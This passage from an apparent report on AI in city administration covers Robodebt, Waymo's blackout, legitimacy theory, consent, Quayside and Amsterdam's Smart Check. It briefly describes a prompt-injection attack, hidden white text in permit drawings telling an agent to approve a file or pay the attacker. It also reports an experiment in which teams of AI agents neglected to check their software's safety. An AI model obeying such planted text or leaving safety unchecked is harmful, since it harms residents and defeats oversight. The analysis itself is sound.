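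Outside checks did not stop it either. The national ombudsman cleared the scheme in April 2017, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled him during his investigation. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the government kept using it against other people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials identify tribunal cases that raise wider issues and bring them to senior staff, which would directly address the problem of the 50 identical appeals.

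The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, after its chief legal adviser found that parts of the process broke the law. The new government that took office in 2022 set up the royal commission. Unlike MyCity, Robodebt ended under the government that had created it, but only after four years.

### Teams of agents

An agent takes many steps, and small errors add up. If ten independent steps each go right 99 percent of the time, all ten go right only about 90 percent of the time. Recent experiments also suggest that agents may each do their own part while nobody checks the whole.

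Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to single agents and to teams in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs $1,445 a patient on average.

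Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running the same version of Anthropic's Claude, and the manager gave each programmer one piece of the software. The researchers tested five versions and ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable version, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the others. A city therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that did well on one job will do well on another.

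To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. It checked whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that the program was missing patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use when bystanders each leave an emergency to someone else. Across the five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16 percent on the news task. Neither figure proves that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them without controlling them.

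The evidence on remedies is stronger, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviews focused on safety. Neither did making every programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down what the whole system had to do to be safe, and one programmer had to make sure it did, with authority to change anyone's work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams up to the level of single agents. On the news task, it brought them within a few points of that level, except for one model's teams, which remained 8 points short.

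A permit office could copy this fairly cheaply. If separate agents read the drawings, check the zoning, collect the fee and issue the permit, another could be assigned to check the finished permit and given the power to stop it. The experiments used simulated tasks and only Claude models, so a city would still have to test this on its own work. They also compared teams of agents with single agents, not with people, and human departments can leave problems for each other to handle too.

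### San Francisco's blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. The incident shows what can happen when a city's streets depend on an automated system, although it is not an example of AI administration, because Waymo is a private company under state regulation.

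Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes to ask a person at the company to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Just over 800 cars entered the blackout area and stopped 1,593 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Some accounts wrongly give 1,593 as the number of cars.

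A safeguard that works every day can fail quite suddenly when demand rises a little above its limit. In March 2026 Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If all 70 are on duty and each request takes two minutes, they can answer 35 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 40, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour it holds 300 cars, and a car joining it waits more than eight minutes.

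The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026). City staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Stanford CIS, a centre for technology and law, noted that some taxis were blocking others, so workers might have to move one car before they could clear another.

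On an ordinary day, Waymo's taxis compare well with human drivers. The company reports 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco. The blackout also caught human drivers in gridlock, but they did not all have to wait for permission from the same 70 people, as the taxis did. The taxis can be safer on average and still all fail at once, as happened with the faulty rule in the rent system.

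Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it lets the software decide more on its own in conditions where the company originally wanted a person to check. From July 2026, a California law required operators to connect emergency crews with a human within 30 seconds.

An attacker could cause the same overload on purpose by switching off the traffic lights, and could time it to do the most harm, such as during a large fire. Because agents read what strangers send them, an attacker could also give them instructions. An applicant for a building permit could hide text in the drawings, white on a white page, that tells the agent to approve the file. False information makes a scoring model produce a wrong score, but it might lead an agent that can change records and move money to pay the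 attacker.

### What better models fix

Better models avoid many wrong answers. MyCity used 2023 technology, and a current model given New York's labour law should answer the question about tips correctly. Current models are also much less likely to misread a payslip or mistranslate a letter, but they can still repeat an error from the city's own website.

A better model will still apply a bad rule, such as an instruction to divide annual income by 26. It could, however, detect that the payslips in a file contradict the resulting average and alert an official. This might have helped in Michigan if the system had also been set up to request information from claimants, since new information from them led to 15 percent of the reversals in the staff-handled cases. It would probably have helped less in Australia, where officials had already received warnings from lawyers and their own staff.

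More capable AI should make some outages less disruptive, since a driverless car that can handle a junction where the traffic lights are out does not need to wait for advice. But more capable systems still need electricity and a working network. Greater capability also gives a city more reason to use the same model for permits, payments and phone calls, and one fault at the supplier could then stop all three at once. Without staff who can take over, the city would have to wait for the supplier to fix it.

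Automation may make harmful policies easier to carry out. A council that wants eligible families to give up on claiming benefits currently needs forms and clerks to discourage them, and some of those clerks will help the families anyway. An AI system could keep politely asking each family for one more document, in the family's own language, for as long as the council wanted.

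## Whether an AI system can govern legitimately

A homeowner has to stop work when a building inspector orders her to. She can ignore a passer-by who shouts the same thing, even if he is right that the scaffolding is about to fall. The inspector has legitimacy, which is the right to make binding decisions, and being correct is not enough to acquire it.

Whether people believe that an authority has this right is a separate question. Philosophers call a state a "de facto authority" if it keeps order and people generally obey because enough of them think it has the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) notes that many theorists in other fields would call that state legitimate. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts both uses of the word but thinks it worth distinguishing them. People who debate AI often fail to do so.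 *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) complains that critics of automated decisions appeal to legitimacy without engaging with political philosophers' work on it.

A city needs its residents to believe it has the right to govern, as well as the right itself, because it cannot check that everyone follows its rules. Good service does not guarantee that belief. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives the example of social media companies, which let far more people speak in public, though the public still questioned their right to set the rules. Residents can also believe a system has the right to govern when it does not. A kind-sounding chatbot might persuade tenants to accept unlawful refusals, and a survey of those tenants would find high perceived legitimacy.

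### Three sources of legitimacy

Political scientists judge legitimacy by who decides, how they decide and how good the results are. Their terms come largely from debates about the European Union, which makes a lot of law at some distance from voters. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and representation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process that connects the two. Adapting Abraham Lincoln's phrase, she describes input as government by and of the people, output as government for the people, and throughput as government with the people.

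| Source | What it depends on | In a permit office |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Citizens have a say in who governs and what the rules are | Residents elect the council that passes the building code |
| Throughput | The process is accountable, transparent and open to those affected | Applicants get reasons, and somebody answers for mistakes |
| Output | The decisions solve the problem | Safe extensions get permits quickly and unsafe ones do not |

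Scholars often assume that input and output can make up for each other, so that good results excuse a lack of participation, or voters' approval excuses bad results. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, argue that throughput is different, because a careful process cannot make up for a lack of either, while a bad process can cast doubt even on a policy that voters chose and that works. In Michigan's fraud program, for example, recovering money from people who had cheated was a lawful aim, but many of the accused could not find out what they had supposedly done, so even the correct accusations became hard to trust.

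The usual case for AI administration is about output, because it promises faster and more accurate decisions. It can also affect input, even when residents still elect the same council, because whoever turns the council's law into software can change it. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a Colorado benefits system with more than 900 rules that had never gone through the required public comment. It denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which Colorado law did not allow. In these cases, the system applied the programmers' version of the law instead of the one the elected legislature had passed.

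### Abu Dhabi's good results

Abu Dhabi is a good test of whether results alone can make a government legitimate. Its government runs fast digital services, but voters cannot remove it. In a survey by the communications firm Edelman, 86 percent of respondents in the United Arab Emirates said they trust the government.

The survey result is evidence of perceived legitimacy. It covers the whole country and is about government in general, so it cannot show what people think of AutoGov. Prosperity or safe streets may explain more of the trust than any app, and some people may hesitate to criticise a government that could punish them for it.

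Sincere trust in an AI system may not make its rule legitimate, even if its services deserve that trust. The philosopher John Simmons gives the example of a state that annexes part of another against the inhabitants' will and then governs them well. Many people feel that the annexing state still has no right to be there. Philosophers who think that a state earns its right to govern by achieving urgent ends, such as peace and basic justice, reply that real annexations nearly always bring violence and unfair treatment, which may influence how people react to the imaginary one.

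de Jongh and Theuns (2017), in *Democratic legitimacy, desirability and deficit in EU governance*, argue that strong performance makes a government desirable without making it democratically legitimate. The distinction fits Abu Dhabi well. A driver whose licence renews itself has every reason to want the service to continue, but her satisfaction does not settle who should control it.

Input also matters in practice because good results may not last. Much of the value of being able to remove a government is that people can do so when its output gets worse. New York's chatbot went offline after a new mayor took office. Abu Dhabi's rulers could withdraw a bad system in a day without having to win an argument or an election, but nobody can make them do it.

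### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher made the best-known argument that automated government is a danger to legitimacy. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government organised around computer algorithms. He does not mean that machines seize power, and he includes systems that people supervise. He also sets privacy aside, because his worry is that the public will no longer understand how the government reaches decisions. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

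1. Legitimate public decisions need procedures that people can understand and take part in.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves people less room to understand and take part.
3. So growing reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher adapted his argument from David Estlund's argument about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If results were all that mattered, and some group were better at getting them, everyone ought to let that group rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because he thinks people are entitled to reasons they can understand. Danaher thinks software creates the same problem, perhaps in a worse form, because even its makers may be unable to give reasons for its decisions.

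Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item on whichever shelf has space, so a book may sit next to a saucepan. The system wastes less space and fills orders faster. The workers know what the system is for, but none of them could find the book without its directions. Danaher fears that governments will gradually end up in a similar position, with a good reason for each step.

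Danaher's claim that people must be able to understand public decisions is quite demanding. He says taxpayers must be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that it does this, because a state that coerces people should treat them as equals. This argument is persuasive for a system like Rotterdam's, which singled out individuals for investigation, but less persuasive for the traffic lights in midtown Manhattan. Hardly any driver could say why the software has made a light red for 50 seconds rather than 40, and it would be odd to call the red light illegitimate. Everyone at the junction gets the same light, and a badly timed one delays them by a minute. How much people need to understand seems to depend on how much is at stake and on whether the decision treats one person differently from others.

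Participation needs a similar qualification. A homeowner has no vote on her neighbour's permit and would probably not want her neighbours to vote on hers. She participates by voting in council elections and by challenging the decision on her own permit.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to the public. On this view, if a woman cannot appeal the loss of her benefit because nobody can tell her the reason, the fault is that she cannot appeal. Volkov also argues that algorithms do not seem to have such duties, so standards devised for human rulers apply to them with less force. This would matter a good deal if an algorithm ruled in its own name, but a city that installs one still has all its duties to residents, and it can violate them by using software it cannot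 explain.

Danaher gives three reasons for his other premise, that algorithms leave less room for understanding. First, companies keep their code secret, and governments keep theirs secret so that people cannot game it. Second, machine-learning systems follow rules that no person wrote. Third, programmers build new systems on top of old ones until nobody understands how the whole thing works. At least the first two reasons applied to Rotterdam's model.

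However, Danaher was writing before current language models. A homeowner can now give a model a photo of a refusal letter and get a clear explanation of the rule it cites, which is more than many residents could get from the office that sent it. Danaher did consider giving everyone a personal AI assistant, but doubted that it would help, because governments and large companies would still have better data and ordinary people would depend on whoever built the assistant. He also cited evidence from chess that the best human partners in human-computer teams were those who deferred to the computer.

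The point about data still stands, because no assistant can explain a score from a model the city keeps hidden. The chess comparison is weaker, because a chess partner wants the best move, while the homeowner wants to know whether the city followed its own rules. An assistant that points her to the right clause has helped her take part. So AI can increase or reduce people's understanding, and the premise holds mainly for systems that make or shape decisions out of public view.

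Even if both premises are granted, the argument shows only that legitimacy is under threat. Danaher judges procedures partly by their results, and he accepts that software might catch tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, or avoid some of the biases of human officials. A loss of understanding therefore counts against a system without settling whether a city should use it. He doubts that human review would easily solve the problem. Reviewers who cannot interpret the system cannot meaningfully check it, and if only specialists can interpret it, residents would be ruled by specialists instead of software.

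### Whether officials are easier to understand

Human bureaucracies are opaque too. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argues that American law has never required complete transparency from agencies. If an inspector fines a food company for storing its products too warm, she has to show that her thermometer is accurate, but not explain how it works. He thinks an agency could likewise state what its algorithm is for and what data it uses, and show that it does at least as well as the previous method. Judges already defer to experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Caputo quotes Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens as saying "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" about a technical dispute over air pollution.

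The comparison with a thermometer works when there is an independent way to check the reading. Flint's model of lead pipes would meet that condition, because crews could dig and look. A score for how badly a family needs help with its rent can't be checked this way, because there is no agreed true value to compare it with. An inspector who uses a thermometer also still decides whether to impose a fine, and how large.

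Coglianese also argues that software can be more faithful to elected lawmakers than officials are. It has no interests of its own, while some of the thousands of officials a programme relies on will shirk or take bribes. It also needs a precisely stated goal, which forces lawmakers to say what they want. But Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that this faithfulness can be dangerous, because the software carried out an unlawful instruction exactly, while front-line staff at least objected.

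One clear advantage of human officials is that outsiders can usually tell who is responsible for a decision, even when they cannot understand it. A clerk's mind is as opaque to outsiders as any neural network, and the reason she gives for a refusal may not be her real one. But her manager can discipline her, a judge can question her under oath, and an applicant may change her mind. A city can keep this advantage when it automates, but only if it names an official who must answer for the system and can change what it does.

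### Agencies that give away their expertise

Calo and Citron's more fundamental objection is that automation can remove the reason for giving unelected agencies power. American legislatures hand over some of their authority because the world is complicated and agencies have experts who can adapt to new conditions. An agency that automates its work with a system it does not understand and cannot adjust no longer has the qualities that justified giving it power. Better appeals would not solve this, because they would not restore the agency's claim to decide in the first place.

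Their main example is the Arkansas agency that arranges home care for disabled people. Nurses used to visit people and assess how much care they needed. In 2016 the agency replaced these assessments with an algorithm, hoping to save money. The algorithm cut one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", and nearly half of the recipients were worse off. In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the algorithm worked. They had not noticed the errors that the recipients' lawyers found, and in many cases lacked the expertise to find them. The court stopped the agency from using the algorithm.

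Calo and Citron think this is worse than hiring a private contractor, because a contractor's staff can have expertise, use their judgement and give reasons. They suggest that if an agency contributes no knowledge of its own, the legislature might as well buy the software directly. A council could say the same of a buildings department that bought a permit system and then laid off its examiners.

Calo and Citron acknowledge that their examples come mostly from lawsuits, so these are probably among the worst cases, although others may have escaped notice. Courts did stop some of these systems. Agencies could in principle learn how their software works and leave room for discretion, but Calo and Citron doubt that many will.

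Automation can also add expertise. Coglianese cites the US agency for veterans' health care, which adopted an algorithm to identify veterans at high risk of suicide because it did so better than experienced psychiatrists. Flint's water department had so little reliable knowledge of its own pipes that the model could displace hardly any expertise. Calo and Citron recommend that agencies choose technology that improves the agency's knowledge, so they would not object to a tool that does this. Their argument applies less directly to a mayor, who has authority because she won an election and may have no technical expertise. It applies best to the departments under her, whose decisions residents accept partly because they assume that somebody there knows the subject.

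### Could a reliable system have authority?

If expertise helps to justify authority, then a very reliable AI system might have some authority of its own. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz provides the best case for this. *The Problem of Authority* defends what he calls the service conception, on which authorities exist to serve the people they direct. On this view, the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement.

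Suppose a homeowner wants to remove a wall without bringing down the roof. Her own judgement about such things is right 70 percent of the time, and the city's permit system is right 98 percent of the time. She will be right 98 percent of the time if she always follows the system, but only 70 percent of the time if she follows it only when she agrees with it, because she is then relying on her own judgement. For this reason, Raz thinks that a legitimate directive replaces a person's own judgement on the question, rather than being one more consideration for her to weigh.

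An AI system could meet Raz's standard for legitimate authority, but it must also base its decisions on reasons that apply to the people it directs, such as the safety of a homeowner's roof. A system that refuses difficult permit applications to shorten the queue would fail, however consistent it was. Raz also excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, so the system might have authority over the homeowner's roof beams but not the layout of her kitchen.

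People must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* treats this condition as a weakness in Raz's theory, but it is a useful requirement for software. The homeowner does not need to know how the permit system works if the city publishes independent tests of how often its decisions are right. Without such tests, she has no good reason to give up her own judgement, even if the system is excellent.

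Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason. If a retired engineer lives next door to the homeowner, she would do well to follow his advice about the wall, but he has no right to give her orders or to fine her when she ignores him. His knowledge gives her a reason to believe what he says. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, makes the same distinction for AI between theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, and practical authority, which gives them reasons to act.

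Darwall's objection is strong because a permit system with a perfect record would still be in the engineer's position until the city gave its decisions legal force. Raz's account can explain why a city might sensibly rely on such a system for technical questions with checkable answers. It gives much less support to a system that ranks families by need, because nobody can say how often the ranking is right. In either case, the system's power to bind people has to come from a government that already has it.

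### Two permit offices

The arguments so far do not separate how good the decisions are from who makes them. A hypothetical case with two permit offices does. Both offices receive the same 1,000 applications, approve the same 940, refuse the other 60 and send identical letters on the same day. In the staffed office, examiners decide, their manager can overrule them, and the manager answers to an elected council. In the automated office, software decides and nobody can overrule it. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) uses a similarly extreme case, in which AI replaces judges instead of assisting them, because it shows more clearly what is at stake.

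The staffed and automated offices initially issue the same decisions, but the automated office has no way to correct mistakes. If one of the 60 refusals rests on a misread drawing, the applicant to the staffed office can have it reversed, while the applicant to the automated office cannot. The two sets of decisions would soon differ as the staffed office corrected its errors.

The power to overrule the automated office would matter even if neither office in the example ever made a mistake. Nobody could know in advance that a system would never be wrong, and the rules might change even if it never was. Suppose residents elect a council that wants to allow taller extensions. The staffed office would begin to approve them, but a system that nobody could overrule, including the council, would go on refusing. Residents would have lost their say over the building code, however well the software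 applied the old one.

Nobody answers for the automated office's decisions, either. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a human must always be answerable for some public decisions, however capable the software becomes. It bases this on what it means to exercise authority over people, not on doubts about the software's quality. It calls government that can act but lacks legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency".

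Two more offices help to show whether the trouble comes from the software or from the lack of anyone to overrule it.

| Office | Who decides | Who can overrule | What an applicant lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed | Examiners | Manager, council and courts | Little, if these work |
| Automated and final | Software | Nobody | Correction, an answerable official, a hearing |
| Automated with real review | Software | An official with the time and power to do it | A hearing, unless she asks for review |
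| Staffed and final | Examiners | Nobody | Correction and an answerable official |

An office whose human examiners nobody can overrule has most of the same faults as an automated office. Adding real review to the automated office removes most of those faults. So legitimacy depends much more on whether people can contest and change the decisions than on whether a human makes them.

The remaining concern is whether people have a chance to be heard. Coglianese, who is otherwise optimistic about automated government, worries that it will lack empathy, and thinks people need opportunities to speak to a human who acknowledges their situation. Most applicants for a routine permit would probably give this up for a quicker answer. But a mother about to lose her housing benefit may feel that the government has not treated her properly if no person listened to her, even if the decision was correct.

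### How people judge automated decisions

Experiments can show whether the public makes similar distinctions, but they measure perceived legitimacy and cannot establish the right to rule. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, covers a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich that compared human, automated and mixed decision-making. People saw AI as less legitimate than human decision-makers overall, and consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They objected less when AI supported humans who still made the decision, which agrees with the thought experiment in one respect. The experiment took place before most people had used a capable language model, so attitudes may have changed.

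In a 2023 online experiment in Belgium, also covered by the review, more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again. People who knew more about AI were more willing to use it, whatever explanation they received. Detailed explanations may therefore not be enough for a city to win residents over. The researchers suggested that human involvement and a way to appeal might be more effective.

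In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) built an AI interviewer that asked people about their experiences of policy issues. An interactive display then showed how much support a policy was likely to have, alongside the experiences people had described. All 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display nevertheless saw the decisions as more legitimate, and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views.

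This is encouraging because almost anyone will accept a decision that gives them what they want, but losing is harder to accept. Still, 181 people is a small sample, and attitudes in an experiment may not survive the loss of something that matters, such as a parking space or a school. The result also shows how much a display can change participants' beliefs even when they lose either way. A city could use a similar display to help people accept a fair compromise or to calm them down after a bad decision.

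### Governing society and completing a task

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to AI far more capable than themselves. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think humanity will hand over such decisions and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, both publicly supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

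Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

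All these leaders have commercial reasons to sound reassuring, but Amodei's distinction is worth testing on a city. Driving is a task because the passenger chooses where to go and the legislature sets the speed limit. Checking whether a drawing shows a fire exit is also a task. Deciding how many exits a building needs is governing, because it means weighing safety against cost for everyone who will live there.

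Much of a city's work involves both completing tasks and exercising power. A system that refuses a permit completes a task for the buildings department and exercises power over the homeowner. Adding up the points on New York's Homebase questionnaire is a very simple task, but whoever sets the threshold decides which families get fuller help. If a city lets software adjust that threshold to fit the budget, it has delegated a political choice without announcing that AI now governs. The size of a job is therefore a poor guide to which side of Amodei's line it falls on. A more useful test is whether residents can still change the rule and undo the decision through people they can vote out or take to court.

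## Resident consent and the right to refuse

Residents who can vote out a mayor have some control over the city's software, but they may not have agreed to it. Consent is agreement by residents that counts as authorising a system, and it is distinct from using the system or failing to object to it. A driver who asks a city chatbot where she can park does not, by doing so, authorise the city to let it decide her appeal against a parking fine.

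Suppose a building department asks a homeowner whether software may decide her permit. Her "yes" counts only if she knows what the software will decide and what it will look at. She also needs a real alternative, such as an examiner who will read her drawings within a few weeks. Finally, she needs the power to refuse: if she ticks "no", the department must not use the software on her file. If the examiner takes a year, she has no real choice, even if the city has explained everything clearly.

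City governments do not need everyone's consent for everything. Restaurant owners have to accept inspections, for example, because a city could not enforce its hygiene rules if they were free to refuse. Consent matters most when a city justifies a system by claiming that residents agreed to it.

### Living in a city is weak evidence

John Locke made the classic case that people consent to a government by living under it. He argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws while there, even if they only rent a room for a week or travel freely on the highway.

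David Hume argued in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that staying is little proof of consent when people cannot afford to leave. He thought a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages has no free choice about his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and is then said to accept the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea. A New Yorker can move to New Jersey more easily than Hume's peasant could emigrate, but if she has a job, a cheap apartment and a mother nearby, her staying is very little evidence of what she thinks of the city's software.

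Hume allowed that a foreigner who settles in a country, knowing its government beforehand, comes closest to real tacit consent. That describes many people in Abu Dhabi, where most residents are foreigners, but someone who arrived in 2015 could not have taken AutoGov into account. Locke's argument has a similar limit, because he wanted to explain why people should obey the law in general. If Locke was right, a resident may have to comply with a decision, but that doesn't mean she approved of how the city made it.

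### Individual consent, collective consent and consultation

Individual consent suits services that a resident asks for, but not street cameras, because the city would have to switch a camera off for everyone whenever one pedestrian refused. It also fails for fraud checks, because people who are cheating would be the first to opt out.

In such cases a city needs collective consent, through an elected council or a public vote, which can bind people who disagree. The council must know what it is approving. A council that passes a budget with one line for "analytics software" has not really agreed to a system that ranks families. The council must also be free to say no, or to change its mind later, as some American cities have done with licence-plate readers.

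When a city consults residents, it asks what they think but still makes the decision itself, so consultation is neither kind of consent. Consultation can improve a system and expose its faults, but the city should not count attendance at a meeting as support, because residents may come to speak against the system.

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, made the same complaint in "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969). Her ladder has eight rungs. She did not regard the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because officials may listen but need not act. Residents have real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

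The ladder is a good way to check what a city means by "engagement". It is less useful as a guide to how much power residents should have, because a neighbourhood with complete control could keep out a homeless shelter, and people elsewhere in the city also have a claim to a say in that decision.

### Quayside

Toronto's Quayside project shows how hard it can be to work out who is able to consent. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public corporation created by the federal, provincial and city governments, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a 12-acre site on the lakefront. Sidewalk's plan, published in June 2019, was more than 1,500 pages long and proposed timber towers, heated pavements, underground delivery robots and sensors to manage traffic and energy. It also covered a wider district of about 190 acres.

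Waterfront Toronto's appointed board had to vote on the plan, and parts of it would then have needed approval from the city council and other governments. Residents could attend meetings and send comments but could not vote on it.

The dispute over data was partly about consent. Sidewalk used the term "urban data" for information collected in places such as streets and parks, where asking each person for consent is impractical. It proposed an independent trust to decide who could collect this data and for what purpose. The privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser in October 2018 because Sidewalk would not guarantee that other companies would remove identifying details from data as they collected it. In 2019 the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued to stop the project, and a residents' campaign called for its cancellation.

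In response to the objections, Sidewalk agreed in October 2019 to return to the 12 acres and drop the trust, leaving data under existing privacy law and public oversight. It withdrew in May 2020, before the board's final vote. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, said it did so because the economic uncertainty of the pandemic had made the 12-acre project too hard to finance without giving up core parts of the plan.

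Bianca Wylie, a prominent local critic, accepted that the changed economy was part of the reason. But *A City is Not a Computer* (Ionescu, 2021) quotes her argument that this explanation "brushes under the rug years of sustained public involvement". The two accounts are compatible, because public pressure had shrunk the project and left it less able to absorb a shock to the property market. Nobody can say whether the board would have approved it, so Toronto neither gave collective consent to Quayside nor formally refused it.

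### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam came much closer to using its system on everyone. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job caseworkers had done. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

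The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. Its designers left out sex, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose scores people could trace back to the characteristics it used.

In autumn 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory group of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The group's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the group wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

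In the first tests, in 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence and others less. For example, it reduced the influence of cases in which applicants with a non-Western nationality had needed investigation. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few governments do before they automate a job.

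| Who screened the applications | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The city measured bias by the share of everyone in a group whom the model flagged by mistake, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the first model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch ones, which looks unfair to the non-Dutch. But the model looked unfair to the Dutch when judged by the share of flags that were mistaken, which was 40 percent for Dutch applicants and 33 percent for non-Dutch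 ones. Reweighting narrowed the gap on the city's measure, but it widened the gap on the other and made the model less fair to full-time parents.

Choosing between these measures is a political decision. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected city councillor, thought the council should have debated what counts as bias and when profiling is justified. Instead, councillors learned about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was meant to start, and she felt the city was informing them rather than asking them.

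The Smart Check pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Unlike the earlier tests, it could lead to a real investigation of the applicant. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry states that every application went through the model, and it describes no way for an applicant to decline. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that warranted closer review.

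Some of this was probably easy to fix. More than half the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people, so the model's threshold was likely too low. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

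Staff had wanted another year or so to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council replied that her group had always called the old process discriminatory. Nobody had asked benefit recipients to consent to that process either, so in that respect it was no better than Smart Check.

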